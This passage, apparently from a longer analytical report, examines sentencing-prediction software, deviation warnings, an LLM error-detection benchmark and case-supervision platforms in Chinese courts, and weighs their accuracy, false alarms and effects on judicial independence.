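The best-known system is Shanghai's 206 system, which the city's high court built with the technology company iFlytek. More than 400 officials from the courts, the prosecution service and the police advised about 300 iFlytek employees on the legal standards to write into the code. The main concern was wrongful convictions. Official reports at the launch blamed wrong decisions on weak or illegal evidence, careless examination of evidence and differences between the people handling cases. The software checks whether each required piece of evidence is in the file. In 2019 a Shanghai police officer said that it made it impossible for police to fabricate evidence. That is hard to believe, because a file containing a false statement can still pass a check for missing documents.

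One of the system's several functions is to recommend sentences to judges and prosecutors. Its developers trained it on the statutory penalties, baselines, final sentences, and aggravating and mitigating factors in criminal case documents. It is therefore one of the predictive systems, although the baseline sentences in its training data come from judges who were following the guidelines. Other provinces, including Anhui, Guizhou and Henan, have adopted similar iFlytek systems.

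With Little Judge Bao, the user has to decide whether the defendant is an accessory before ticking the box. A system that extracts the facts from the case file saves this work, but it can misread a document, and a judge who didn't enter the facts has less reason to check them. Bai lists extraction errors among the causes of his study's worst predictions, even though he had corrected his software repeatedly.

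Beijing's courts use their own system, Rui Judge ("wise judge"), which assists with both the trial and the sentence. It is less clear what the judge has to enter or when the system proposes a sentence. Judges in the two cities use different systems to apply the same criminal code, and systems in different provinces have reportedly given conflicting results for the same case. A tool meant to make sentences more consistent within a province can therefore preserve differences between provinces.

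### How predictable sentences already are

A sentencing aid can only make sentences more consistent if they are inconsistent to begin with. Bai, a law professor at Peking University, measured how consistent sentences were for the offence of causing a serious traffic accident. He took every judgment on the offence from China Judgments Online and calculated how much of the variation in prison terms could be explained by legally relevant facts, such as the number of deaths and whether the driver fled. If the figure were 100%, those facts would determine the sentence exactly.

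| Sample | Judgments | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2015 | 147,229 | 30.5% |
| 2014–2015 only | 92,390 | 51.1% |
| 2014–2015, without the roughly 10% that fit worst | about 83,000 | 73.4% |

Bai attributes the first improvement to the 2014 guidelines, which narrowed judges' discretion. That is plausible, but he had no comparison group, such as an offence the guidelines did not cover. The full sample also pools 15 years, during which the general level of sentences may have changed for other reasons.

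The second improvement came from Bai removing the cases his model predicted worst, which would improve any model's fit, and not from a change in what courts did. He removed them because some were extraction errors and he wanted a cleaner formula for predictions. But he acknowledges that others may reflect legitimate factors the judgment didn't mention, such as compensation or the victim's forgiveness. So 73.4% measures how well the formula fits the cases he kept, and 51.1% is the better guide to how predictable the courts were.

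The resulting formula starts at 115.8 days and adds 329.7 for each death and 591.3 if the driver fled. It gives about 1,036 days for a driver who was fully responsible, killed one person and fled. The average for such cases in the cleaned sample was close to that, at 1,015 days. But even after Bai had removed the outliers, sentences for drivers with the same recorded facts ranged from 510 to 1,530 days, or 17 to 51 months. Some of that gap is presumably due to facts nobody recorded. A judge who sees only the 1,036-day figure would not know how much sentences varied.

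In another of Bai's examples, an unlicensed driver seriously injured one person and fled. The court sentenced the driver to 1,260 days. Bai gives the prediction as 837 days, which suggests that the sentence was too harsh, but his published coefficients add up to 901. The formula deducts 64 days for surrendering to the police, which equals the difference, so the description of the case probably left out a surrender. Anyone can find this discrepancy because Bai printed the whole formula, whereas a judge could not check a system this way if its weights were a trade secret.

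The formula also leaves out whether the court will suspend the prison term, which probably matters most to the defendant. It predicts only the term's length in days. Courts suspended about 83% of the prison terms for this offence, so most of these drivers stayed out of prison if they kept to the conditions. The share ranged from 53% in Beijing to 97% in Ningxia. Bai found that most of the legal factors affected suspension too.

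Prison terms for intentional injury, by contrast, were already highly regular in the 303,256 judgments that Wang Yue (2020) analysed in *Empirical Test on the Standardization Level of Sentencing*. Judges followed the core of the three-step method, their starting points and baselines agreed closely with the guidelines, and only a few factors deviated from them. Wang Yue attributes this partly to judges' wish to avoid the risks of deciding for themselves. Judges are responsible for their cases for life, which gives them good reason to stay close to a published rule.

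An aid that applies the guidelines would therefore add little consistency in injury cases, though it might save time and catch mistakes. Traffic cases seem to leave more room for improvement. But not all unexplained variation is arbitrary, and the part that depends on who the judge is gives a better indication of what an aid could remove. Wu Yuhao (2021), in *The Boundaries of Sentencing Discretion*, estimates that the judge accounts for 5% to 11% of the differences in sentences for five offences in Beijing. This is serious for a defendant who is assigned a harsh judge, but it is far less than the half that Bai's model left unexplained.

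Wang Yue also warns that the rules may be wrong, and that judges who always follow them will repeat the error and lose the experience they would need to recognise it. Peng, for instance, found that in theft cases mitigating factors affected prison terms less than aggravating factors did. A predictive system trained on those judgments would reproduce the imbalance as if the law required it.

### Advice that comes through the prosecutor

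Sentencing aids can influence even a judge who doesn't use them, because prosecutors use them too. In most criminal cases, the prosecutor now proposes a sentence before the judge decides.

This follows from the guilty-plea system that China wrote into its Criminal Procedure Law in 2018. A defendant who admits guilt and accepts punishment can expect leniency, and the court "generally should" adopt the prosecutor's recommendation. Guiding opinions from 2019 tell prosecutors that they should normally recommend an exact sentence rather than a range. According to Wang Gang (2021), in *Standardising Sentencing Recommendations in Guilty-Plea Cases*, the system covered more than 80% of cases by December 2019. Between January 2019 and August 2020, it determined the outcome for 1,855,113 defendants.

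Scholars dispute how free the judge remains. Chen Weidong (2020), in *Sentencing Recommendations in Guilty-Plea Cases*, concedes that "generally should" can only mean "should". But the law makes an exception for obviously improper recommendations, and in his view the court decides which ones are. He would limit exact recommendations to simple, minor cases until China has finer guidelines. Zhou Guangquan (2020), in *The Practice of Sentencing and Its Future Direction*, rejects the idea that an agreement between prosecutor and defendant binds the judge, and says that a judge may change the sentence when the defence lawyer raises a sound objection. The prosecutors' own 2021 rules require evidence for each factor and set out how to adjust a recommendation that the court does not accept, according to Xinhua's *China's procuratorates optimize sentencing suggestions for guilty pleas* (2021).

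*Bindingness or Determinacy* (Lin and Li, 2026) examines how these recommendations affected sentences in 32,916 drunk-driving judgments. The 2018 law did not make judges more obedient, because they already adopted almost all recommendations before it, and the duty to adopt them apparently made no significant difference to sentences. The form of the recommendation (vague, a range or an exact figure) did make a significant difference, after controlling for other differences between the cases.

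Lin and Li suggest that the exact figure acts as an anchor, a number that pulls later judgments towards it even when people are free to ignore it. They also think that prosecutors and judges had gradually come to agree on what such cases deserve, and that prosecutors then left judges less discretion by recommending ever more precise sentences. If prosecutors have learned what judges will impose, a high adoption rate partly reflects accurate prediction rather than influence over judges. Drunk driving is a minor and repetitive offence, so the pull may be weaker, or at least more visible, in a complicated case.

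The study is about prosecutors' recommendations, whether or not software helped to produce them, but it gives a reason to care how an aid states its advice. An exact number of months probably influences a judge more than a range does, whether it appears on the judge's own screen or in the prosecutor's papers. When it comes from the prosecutor, the judge may not know that a program suggested it. The defendant has also already agreed to the sentence, so the judge would have to upset a settled case to change it.

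The sentence may later become training data for the software. In many guilty-plea cases, the judge writes little more than that the prosecutor's recommendation was appropriate. A predictive system trained on these judgments counts each sentence as a judge's independent opinion, even though the prosecutor may have used a similar system to arrive at it. Sentences would then become more and more uniform without any judge reconsidering whether they were right.

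### Precise sentences and just ones

Wang Yijue's main objection to sentencing aids is that a precise prediction may not be a just sentence. Suppose a crime deserves 12 months, and judges impose anything from 12 to 24, with an average of 18. An aid that draws judges towards the average might narrow the range to between 17 and 19. Sentences would be much more consistent, but defendants who would have received the 12 months they deserved would now get at least 17.

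The cash-machine cases show that this can happen with real sentences. He Peng was sentenced to life in 2002, and so was Xu Ting in 2007. The two sentences were consistent, and if a predictive system had held the judgment against He Peng in its database, that judgment would have been good grounds for proposing life for Xu. The outcome changed because the public found the sentence absurd.

Wang Yijue would build a theory of punishment into the software instead of letting it copy past practice. The program should first work out what the crime deserves, and only then consider what might prevent the offender from committing another. The guidelines mix the two. In the worked example, being an accessory concerns the crime and lowers the sentence to 25.2 months. Recidivism and confession concern the offender and together raise it to 27.7 months. Zhou, who criticises Chinese practice for adding up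 aggravating factors without a ceiling, wants the seriousness of the crime to set the upper limit in principle. If 25.2 months is the most that this crime deserves, the sentence under the guidelines is two and a half months too long. Wang Yijue would accept the excess for now, because China lacks a developed system of preventive measures outside prison for people likely to reoffend. More data on past sentences would not settle this disagreement, because it is about the purpose of punishment.

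The objection is sound, but it applies to the guidelines and to judicial habit as much as to software. Judges who follow their colleagues' usual sentences also reproduce the average. Bai can reply that defendants are still worse off if their sentences also depend on which judge they get, and that vague law lets dishonest officials sell favourable decisions. Consistency also makes a bad average easier to see and correct. If courts routinely impose 18 months where 12 would be right, the SPC can change one number, but it can do little about thousands of judges who each err differently. This works best when the software applies written rules, because the number is then written down and can be changed directly. *Building Sentencing Information Systems* (Cai Xilei, 2023) proposes a compromise that keeps the guidelines as the basis and adds a searchable database showing judges the spread of past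 sentences.

Wang Yijue's second worry is that assistance will turn into control. The SPC's 2022 rules limit AI to an assisting role, but judges may still come to depend on it and drift towards the average. The evidence offered for this is weak, because it consists of reports that judges in Colombia and India took ChatGPT's answers as their conclusions, and a chatbot in a foreign court is not very comparable to a Chinese sentencing aid. Lin and Li's anchoring result is more relevant but also indirect. The mechanism is believable mainly because judges can point to the program if they follow it and turn out to be wrong, but have to defend a departure from it alone.

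The requirements a judge must meet to disagree with the software therefore matter a good deal. Bai insists that his predictions are only for reference and that judges may depart from them, but he wants anyone who favours a departure to carry a heavier burden of argument. Wang Yijue wants few conditions on departures and would for now limit the software to assessing the seriousness of the crime, leaving judges to assess how dangerous the offender is. Courts that have added automatic alerts for unusual sentences have moved towards Bai's position.

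## Deviation warnings

A deviation warning is an alert that software raises when a draft or issued judgment differs greatly from the result the software predicts. A sentencing aid, by contrast, gives its figure before the judge decides. Judges can usually disregard a sentencing aid without anyone noticing, but a warning is harder to disregard because some courts track the judge's response and some send the alert to the judge's superiors.

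### How software decides that a sentence is unusual

In a criminal case the expected result is the sentencing norm, the sentence predicted from past judgments with the same recorded facts. Bai Jianjun argued in 2008 that sentences should be compared with the average of what courts actually impose. For *The Significance of the Average Sentence* (2010), he examined more than 70,000 sentences from 77 courts and found that they were well below the middle of the range the law allows. The typical Chinese sentence therefore looks lenient when compared with the middle of that range, whereas only judges who differ from their colleagues stand out when sentences are compared with the average.

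The simplest test divides the gap by the norm and compares the result with a threshold, t:

|draft − predicted| / predicted > t

Suppose the norm is 12 months and t is 0.3. A draft of 18 months gives 6/12, or 0.5, and triggers an alert. A draft of 15 months gives 0.25 and does not.

This formula gives more weight to a difference of the same length when the normal sentence is short. Three months instead of two is a deviation of 50%, whereas 150 months instead of 120 is only 25%, although the difference is two and a half years. A high threshold also prevents the system from flagging lenient sentences. No sentence can be more than 100% below the norm, so with t set at 1 the system would still flag a sentence more than twice the norm but could never flag one for being too short.

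A fixed threshold also doesn't account for how much judges normally differ. Wu Yuhao points out that a sentence one year above the average may be extreme for an offence where judges give similar sentences, but unremarkable where sentences vary widely. He would measure each deviation in standard deviations, a unit based on how much judges' sentences vary around the average.

### Who receives the alert

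In the early official account by Li and Tian, deviation warnings go to the judge. The system reminds the judge to check again when a judgment differs from earlier ones in similar cases, or when the list of evidence differs from what parties usually submit. The chapter doesn't show a particular court using these warnings. It mentions Zhejiang's courts in this connection, but only for building models to study patterns in their data. It mentions Hebei for a different program, which links all the lawsuits involving the same party to catch repeated or fake claims.

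Two years later, The Diplomat reported that some courts had tried to develop an "abnormal judgment warning" that instead went automatically to the judge's superiors and prompted them to start supervising the judge. It mainly covered sentencing. Neither account gives the threshold for a warning or makes clear whether it arrives in time to change the judgment.

Luo makes the strongest version of the claim in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026). He writes that a draft triggers the alert, that some platforms propose a "correction", and that judges must justify the deviation to court leaders before going ahead. He bases this on fieldwork and documents but cites no rule.

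The nearest national rule is in the SPC's 2015 opinions, which, as The Diplomat notes, tell court leaders to start supervision when a judgment conflicts with similar cases. A leader may then ask for a report, so the judge may well end up explaining the departure. But the rule places the duty on the leaders, and a conflict between judgments triggers it whether or not software detects the conflict. The rule also doesn't require the judge to satisfy a leader before issuing the judgment. Luo's claim is therefore better evidence of practice in the courts he studied than of a duty on every Chinese judge.

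### Shanghai's error-finding models

Shanghai has the best-documented warnings. Since 2023 its courts have been building what they call a "digital court", a large collection of small programs that each search for one kind of mistake. Most of the warnings do not predict a sentence. The fullest account is *On Digital Courts* by Jia Yu (2024), the president of Shanghai's high court. The courts broke down 4.83 million judgments and rulings from six years, together with complaints and other documents, into more than 1.3 billion data points. They also connected about 140 kinds of outside data, such as company registers and population records.

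This lets a program detect problems that no judge could see in a single file. For example, several victims of the same accident may sue separately, and the judgments together may order an insurer to pay more than its compulsory cover limit. A civil court may award money that a criminal court has already ordered the defendant to repay. A party may have died, or a judge may have missed a defendant's earlier drug conviction.

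A model goes through six stages:

1. A judge who keeps meeting a certain mistake proposes a rule for finding it.
2. The judge's team builds the model, runs it on their own court's past cases and checks every suspicious result, adjusting the rule until enough of the results are right.
3. The model searches past cases from the whole city, and the courts concerned check what it finds.
4. If it is still accurate enough, the team connects it to the case-handling system, where it runs automatically at set points such as filing, the hearing or the closing of the case.
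5. The alert goes to a recipient chosen in advance, such as the judge or a court leader, and judges must respond within a set time.
6. The team revises a model that fires too often, that judges rarely find helpful, or that has not fired for a long time. If this fails, the court withdraws it.

The court issues a reminder for a minor defect and orders a correction for a procedural irregularity, but a serious error in a judgment already in force has to go through the legal procedure for reopening cases. Judges risk discipline if they disregard an alert, seriously break the law or procedure, and cause a major error as a result. On paper, then, judges should be able to ignore a mistaken alert without being disciplined.

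The courts' procurement document for the next version of the supervision system, due to be completed by the end of 2026, lists several hundred models. Many check wording, fees or deadlines. Some of the criminal models flag judgments that overlook that a defendant is a recidivist, impose the wrong kind of fine, cite an outdated bribery provision or leave out the defence lawyer's arguments. Another model checks whether a judgment has responded to a guiding case, a duty that courts in Xu's study usually neglected. This is a good use of a warning because the rule is clear and judges often break it.

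According to the document, the system delivers low-risk alerts silently and forces high-risk ones on the judge's attention, but a low-risk alert that goes unanswered for long enough can temporarily become a forced one. Judges mark each alert as helpful or unhelpful and can add that they have checked and changed the text. Reports compare how promptly courts respond to alerts, and they honour the best performers. The courts also want to merge overlapping models, because a single case can set off several at once. This suggests that judges were getting too many alerts.

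Jia reports that by June 2024 the city's courts had proposed more than 6,000 models, built 1,390, extended over 590 to the whole city and connected more than 320 to the case-handling system. About one proposal in 19 had reached the last stage, which suggests that the tests are demanding, though many proposals were presumably still in progress. The totals also include programs unrelated to judicial error, such as one that shares information about domestic violence with the police and the women's federation (Liu 2025, in *China Youth Daily*).

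The only result Jia gives in numbers is that a model found 923 cases in which litigants were suspected of forging car sale agreements and suing to obtain the auction proceeds of valuable Shanghai licence plates. He does not say how many alerts were sent to judges, what share were right or how many judgments were changed. The courts could count at least some of those changes using the option to mark a text as "checked and changed".

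A companion procurement document, for the system that assists judges, says that Shanghai began with supervision and is now extending the models to help judges while they work. Some models already compare a judge's use of discretion with past practice in areas such as drunk driving and the sale of counterfeit goods, and show how typical cases were decided. These come closer to a deviation warning in the original sense, because a judge who sentences a drunk driver more leniently than colleagues may have had a good reason, whereas one who overlooks a drug conviction has made a mistake.

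### How much depends on the judge

Deviation warnings are useful only if some judges sentence differently from the rest. Wu Yuhao tested whether they do, using 47,655 sentences from Beijing's basic courts between 2014 and 2020 for theft, fraud, intentional injury, robbery and causing a serious traffic accident. The sample covers 340 presiding judges.

He divided the variation in prison terms into differences between judges and differences among the cases of the same judge. For theft, these were 18.08 and 214.20, so the judge's share of the total was 7.8%. He then controlled for the recorded facts of each case and calculated how far each judge's sentences were from the average.

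| Offence | Share of variation linked to the judge | Standard deviation between judges | Judges more than two standard deviations from the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 7.8% | 4.3 months | 7.3% |
| Fraud | 6.1% | 11.2 months | 6.1% |
| Intentional injury | 11.3% | 4.8 months | 8.8% |
| Robbery | 7.0% | 10.3 months | 7.7% |
| Traffic accident | 5.3% | 2.8 months | 6.9% |

The third column, the square root of Wu's between-judge variance, shows better than the percentages how much a defendant's sentence can depend on the judge. Wu illustrates the problem by taking 10% of a three-year sentence, about four months, but the percentages are shares of the variation in sentences, not of the sentence itself. The two methods happen to give similar answers for injury, but for fraud and robbery the gap between judges is much larger than the percentages suggest.

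The share attributed to the judge may be too high, because it includes any difference between the courts where the judges sit. If one Beijing district sentences more harshly than another, that appears as a difference between judges. The courts also assign some cases deliberately, so certain judges may get more serious ones. Wu adds that other panel members, the adjudication committee or a superior may have influenced a sentence that his method attributes to the presiding judge.

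Most judges stayed near the average, and Wu wants supervisors to leave them alone and concentrate on the 6% to 9% who were more than two standard deviations away. But if every judge in Beijing moved closer to the average, the standard deviation would shrink too. In a normal distribution, the rule would flag about 5% of judges however small the differences between them. A judge who has tried only a few cases can also be flagged by chance, and for robbery the average was 11 cases per judge.

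Wu is more concerned about judges who deviate for several offences, since this may reflect a generally harsh or lenient outlook. With the threshold at one standard deviation, 73 of the 340 judges, or 21%, deviated for at least two offences. Chance could produce about as many, because roughly a quarter of judges fall outside that threshold for each offence. Even if the deviations are unrelated, a judge who tries four of the five offences has a 26% chance of deviating for at least two. Chance is less likely to explain the seven judges who were unusually harsh for three or more offences, so a supervisor could reasonably start with them.

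Wu's method looks for a pattern across many finished cases, whereas an alert on a draft is based on only one. He turned the method into a program that reads a region's judgments and lists judges who may need correcting. He insists that someone talk to those judges to find out why they deviate before assessing them. The algorithm should be public, and judges should know that it monitors them and be able to object to it.

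### Predicting 460,486 judgments

*Research on Artificial Intelligence Assisted Judge Decision-Making* tried to find individual deviant sentences with neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples. The researchers used 460,486 criminal judgments from 2018, covering 62 charges. They trained four kinds of network to predict the sentence from the text, and compared each prediction with the court's actual sentence.

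For each charge, the researchers calculated an index by dividing the network's median error by the median sentence. The index was highest for selling or spreading obscene material for profit, harbouring offenders and misappropriating funds, and they conclude that deviant sentences are most likely for these charges. That doesn't follow from the index alone, since the network may predict those offences badly, perhaps because the judgments leave out facts that matter.

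Another difficulty is that the networks' input included the court's reasoning as well as its findings of fact. When a harsh judge calls the offence especially serious, that wording raises the predicted sentence and narrows the gap that should trigger an alert. Such a system may therefore be worst at detecting the bad sentences that judges defend most confidently.

To check the method, legal experts examined two representative cases that it had flagged. Their review can show that the alerts made legal sense in those cases, but not what share of the flagged sentences were wrong, let alone how many wrong ones the system had missed. To estimate those figures, the experts would have needed a random sample of both flagged and unflagged cases, preferably without knowing which were which.

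### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate system produces mostly false alarms if wrong judgments are rare. Suppose a court issues 1,000 judgments, of which 50 are wrong. The system flags 40 of the wrong judgments, but also 95 sound ones.

| | Wrong | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The system flags 80% of the wrong judgments and 10% of the sound ones. Yet only 40 of its 135 alerts, about 30%, are correct, so a court leader who took every alert as proof of a mistake would usually be wrong. In a court with only 10 wrong judgments in 1,000, the same system would flag 8 of them along with 99 sound ones, and the share of correct alerts would fall below 8%.

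A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more wrong judgments. Which mistake is worse depends on what a warning requires the judge to do. If the judge spends a minute rereading a paragraph, 40 corrections are worth 95 false alarms. The false alarms are much harder to justify if each requires a written explanation to a superior.

Shanghai's courts deal with part of this problem by testing a model's results before its alerts go live, but they check only the cases the model flagged. In the example, these checks would reveal the 95 false alarms but not the 10 wrong judgments the model missed.

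### When the norm itself is wrong

A norm taken from past sentences cannot reveal a mistake that every judge makes. Suppose a certain theft deserves 12 months, but all the judges in a court impose 18. The predicted sentence will be 18 months, so a draft of 18 will show no deviation. If a new judge drafts the correct sentence of 12 months, the deviation will be 6/18, or 33%. With the threshold at 30%, only the new judge will receive an alert.

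Zhou Guangquan complains that Chinese courts let aggravating factors add up without a limit, which would be an error of this kind. If he is right, the error affects sentences across the country, and comparing Chinese judges with one another will not expose it.

A norm based on the whole country would show that one court is unusually harsh, but it would also flag judges for following their own province's sentencing rules. Wu based his norm on Beijing alone for this reason, so it can't show whether Beijing as a whole is too severe. He defends using the average by arguing that judges adjust to social conditions together. If repeat offending becomes less of a problem, most judges will add less to sentences for it, and a judge who still adds the maximum will stand out. This works when the majority has good reasons for the change, but the calculation would flag the same judge if the reasons were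 bad.

Like sentencing aids, warnings can also change the norm against which sentences are judged. Once sentences cluster more tightly, a rule based on standard deviations begins to flag sentences it would previously have accepted, even though nobody has decided that judges should have less discretion.

### Can language models find the errors?

A large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on large amounts of text and can write and summarise, might avoid some of these problems because it can compare a judgment with the facts and the law instead of with an average. *AR-BENCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 such models on Chinese criminal judgments. The benchmark contains 8,700 single-defendant judgments, some of which were altered to contain an error in the charge, the prison term or the fine. The models had to detect, classify and correct the errors.

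Kimi-K2-Thinking was the best model at detection and was right about 92% of the time, with Qwen3-Max almost as good. Correction was harder, and Qwen3-Max did best with 74%. Two models built for legal work came last at detection, with 48% and 26%. The models were weakest on fines, especially those set by law as a multiple of the sum involved. An ordinary program can do that calculation perfectly once it has the right sum, so Shanghai's rule-based checks are still useful alongside an LLM.

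On a sample of 150 judgments, people were only slightly better than Qwen3-Max at detecting errors but considerably better at correcting them. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better.

The test may also have been easier than real review. To simulate a judge ignoring a mitigating factor, for example, Li and colleagues raised the sentence to at least 90% of the maximum. Real judges' mistakes are often smaller, and competent lawyers may disagree about whether they are mistakes.

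An LLM that checks judgments can also raise more false alerts than correct ones. Qwen3-Max averaged about 90% accuracy across correct and faulty judgments. If it caught 90% of the errors in the court with 50 wrong judgments and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones, it would raise 45 correct alerts and 95 false ones. Only 32% of its alerts would be correct, hardly more than in the earlier example. But an LLM can describe the suspected error, which gives the judge a specific point to check, whereas an alert that gives only the size of a gap leaves the judge to guess the reason.

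### Weighing the warnings

The best argument for deviation warnings is that some misconduct is visible only across many cases. Jia describes how Shanghai's software found that the clients of certain legal representatives received suspended sentences far more often than normal, a possible sign of corruption, though each sentence might look reasonable by itself. The system now alerts court leaders to these representatives' cases, and the leaders must read the judgments closely within a set time. Jia also points out that the older methods, appeals and spot checks of finished cases, miss many errors or find them late, sometimes only after a party has complained repeatedly. Correcting an error while the judgment is still a draft spares the parties that trouble.

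By contrast, Luo argues that the alerts create a presumption against independent reasoning and force unusual cases into a standard form. Fan Chuanming (2024), in *The Judge in Full View*, compares the digital court to a panopticon, a prison designed so that a guard can watch any inmate at any time. He expects it to produce uniformity in form at the expense of the judge's real task of deciding the case. Although Jia is promoting the system, he cites Fan's article and agrees that the platform keeps judges' work under its "gaze" throughout. Wang Yijue also warns that automated sentencing can lose the flexibility of experienced judges.

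None of these critics measures how many justified departures judges have abandoned because of an alert, and a defendant who would have received a lighter sentence never finds out. The effect is likely, though, because giving in to a mistaken alert takes less effort than resisting it.

The objection is weak when the alert concerns a dead party, an exceeded insurance limit or a missing reply to a guiding case, because judges don't need discretion to make these errors. It is much stronger when the alert concerns a sentence that is lawful but unusual. For such sentences, it is better to use the norm in Wu's way, to find judges whose sentences differ over many cases and ask them why. An alert on a single draft does the least harm if it goes only to the judge, shows the range of past sentences and lists the facts behind the prediction. Sending the same alert to a division head gives that superior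 a reason to question a decision that is probably sound.

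## Platforms that monitor judges and their supervisors

Deviation warnings concern the content of a judgment, but Chinese courts also run platforms that track who took each step in a case, when they took it, and whether a superior got involved. Papagianneas describes two in detail, based on the courts' own reports from 2021 and 2020. The high court of Jiangxi built one for all the courts in the province, and the intermediate court of Yibin, a city in Sichuan, built the other for itself and its district courts. Other courts, including Hebei's high court and the Beijing Internet Court, have built similar platforms.

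Most of the monitoring on these platforms runs from the top down, as it usually does at work, but the platforms also record what court leaders do when they supervise a judge.

### The record that leaders avoided

Since the judicial responsibility reform, court leaders have had to record their supervision of the Four Types of cases. Some still intervened without recording it, which could lead to an investigation, and others stopped supervising. Yibin's court also reported that judges resisted supervision because they wanted to try cases independently.

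Some courts first tried to solve this with written rules. In 2019 Shenzhen's intermediate court issued checklists of what leaders could do, and the high courts of Hunan, Ningxia and Jilin also issued rules. A checklist can reassure leaders that a measure is legal, but they can still use the measure without recording it. A shared platform creates the record automatically when a leader supervises a case by choosing a measure from a menu.

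### How Jiangxi's platform works

Jiangxi's courts already handled their cases online, so the high court could add supervision to an existing system. The platform screens each new case file, compares the case with others in the database, identifies its type and assesses its risk. If it classifies the case as one of the Four Types, it immediately alerts a court leader, who must choose a supervisory measure on the platform. Papagianneas assumes that the options match those in the SPC's 2021 guiding opinion, such as reading the file or sending the case to the adjudication committee.

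The platform also monitors 41 "integrity risk nodes", which are presumably the steps where the court thinks misconduct is most likely, and sends a warning when it detects a procedural error. It corrects routine mistakes in the case data automatically. If only the judge can supply the missing information, it sends them a daily reminder.

Another function collects overdue cases from the whole province. An ordinary civil trial should normally end within six months, though the court president can extend the limit. When a case exceeds it, the platform automatically starts the supervision procedure and looks for the cause of the delay.

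The most elaborate function handles reversals. When an appeal court changes a judgment or sends the case back for a new trial, the platform lists the differences between the two rulings and prompts the original judge to respond. The judge can agree or object, and the appeal judge can then defend the reversal. If they still disagree, the dispute goes to a review committee of the high court. The platform selects eligible members from a database, opens an online discussion for them and stores their opinions permanently. In principle, a junior judge can therefore get an appeal judge to justify a decision.

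Higher courts may use the data from all these functions to evaluate both judges and court leaders.

### How Yibin's platform works

Yibin's court wrote the rules before it built the software. Its 2017 rules allowed leaders to approve procedural steps but required them to take questions of substance to the professional judges' meeting or the adjudication committee. The rules also banned oral instructions as a hidden form of the old case-approval system. In 2018 the court specified which cases the Four Types covered, including labour disputes with many litigants, cases involving criminal gangs, and cases in which a party was a government department of the same rank as the court.

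The platform applies these definitions with a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a result. Suppose 60 workers sue a factory for unpaid wages. The first question might be whether the case is a labour dispute, and the second whether the number of workers exceeds a set limit. If both answers are yes, the platform flags the case. A court can easily check and change such rules. They probably work better for group disputes than for conflicts with earlier rulings, because a newly filed case doesn't yet have a judgment to compare with others.

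The alert goes to a court leader, who must review the case and either choose a measure from a list or decline to supervise. The measures in the 2018 rules closely resemble those in the SPC's later guiding opinion. Leaders may not change the ruling themselves, but they may replace the judge or the panel "when necessary". This is a large exception, because a judge who knows about this power may give in to the leader without being replaced.

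Some alerts also go to the court above, which can supervise the case itself or leave supervision to the lower court. Each court decides in advance which cases are sensitive enough to alert the court above.

The platform also records every step the judge takes. If the judge misses a deadline or breaks another procedural rule, the platform can freeze the case until the judge has reported to a leader for review. According to *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems* (Papagianneas, 2021), the court president has to approve the restart, and judges get a warning when a deadline is approaching. A judge can dismiss an ordinary alert but not a freeze. The parties may also suffer, because their case stops while the court deals with the judge's mistake.

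Judges can also request supervision themselves with one click. Leaders can turn the request down if the case isn't one of the Four Types, since judges might otherwise use the button to hand over responsibility for any difficult decision.

### Recording the supervisor

Papagianneas says that Yibin's platform also monitors the leaders who supervise judges. For each flagged case, it records who the judge is, why the system flagged the case, whether the leader accepted the flag and why, which measure the leader chose, and the result. It also records when a leader doesn't respond, so the leader cannot easily claim later not to have known about the case. Leaders are accountable both for neglecting their supervision and for exceeding their powers, and in serious cases the Party's discipline inspectors may step in.

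This solves only part of the problem, because the platform records only what leaders do on it, and a leader can still speak to a judge in private. The system also records when a leader does not respond, so a leader who wants to avoid trouble could choose the mildest measure on the list and say the rest in person. Papagianneas thinks the platforms appear to make improper interference much harder, but he stresses that the courts' reports cannot show whether they do.

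The record is also better evidence of what a leader did than of why they did it. A leader who wants to help a well-connected company can give a plausible legal reason for asking the panel to reconsider its judgment, and in the record this would look like careful supervision.

### Faults that the Jiangxi court admits

The Jiangxi court reported two problems with its platform. Some local courts had made little effort to use it, so awareness and use were low. First-instance judges were reluctant to object when an appeal court reversed them, and appeal judges were unhappy when they did object.

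The low use is surprising because the court describes the platform as unavoidable. Perhaps judges had to process their cases through it but could ignore functions such as the discussion of reversals.

The judges' reluctance is easier to understand. Reversals count against a lower court in its evaluation, so its judges have good reason to contest them. But the appeal court that reversed them will also hear appeals against their future judgments. The platform let junior judges object but did not protect them from the people they objected to.

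### Process controls and performance indicators

These platforms are part of what Chinese courts call trial management, the ways a court restricts and supervises its own judges. Fan Chuanming, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, interviewed court presidents, heads of division and managers in 2023 and 2024. In *The Operating System and Institutional Logic of Trial Management* (2024), he distinguishes controls on a case in progress, evaluation of finished cases, and review before a judgment is issued.

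Courts originally tracked ongoing cases with paper forms that travelled with the file. They could not check everything, so they checked only certain points in the procedure, such as filing and the start of each time limit. Software has since added guidance on how to decide the case, backed by deviation warnings. The number of checks varies from court to court. In *The Judge in Full View*, Fan mentions a Shanghai system with 23 warning points for visible mismatches, and one in Taizhou, Zhejiang province, with 60 risk indicators and red, yellow and blue alerts.

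Courts evaluate finished cases by inspecting a selection of files and calculating performance indicators. The SPC piloted a new national set of indicators in 2023 and brought it fully into force in 2024. One indicator is the ratio of proceedings to disputes. If 100 disputes lead to 142 proceedings, because some go to appeal or retrial, the ratio is 1.42. The SPC considers anything from 1.41 to 1.54 reasonable.

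One basic court that Fan studied set a target of 1.42 for 2023. No single judge controls that figure, so the court's managers turned it into three targets for each judge: how often parties accepted the first judgment, how often they later petitioned for a retrial, and how often the losing side complied voluntarily. Judges who missed a target lost points in their annual evaluation and could not receive awards.

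Some judgments deserve an appeal, and a judge can't tell from an average ratio like this whether a particular one does. But a judge with a target to meet has a reason to prefer the outcome the parties are least likely to contest.

In July 2024 the SPC announced that 23 of its 26 indicators had improved over the year before. The national average was within the target range for all 20 indicators that had one. Fan points out that courts may have become better at judging or merely better at producing the right figures. One of his interviewees said that courts had achieved the numbers by controlling which cases they accepted. Another, a manager, said that judges were actually chasing the indicators, and that this was no longer just a risk.

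Time limits lead to similar behaviour. Some courts stop accepting cases towards the end of the year, and a platform that tracks overdue cases cannot count a case the court hasn't accepted. Other courts compete on speed by setting internal deadlines of half or two-thirds of the legal limit.

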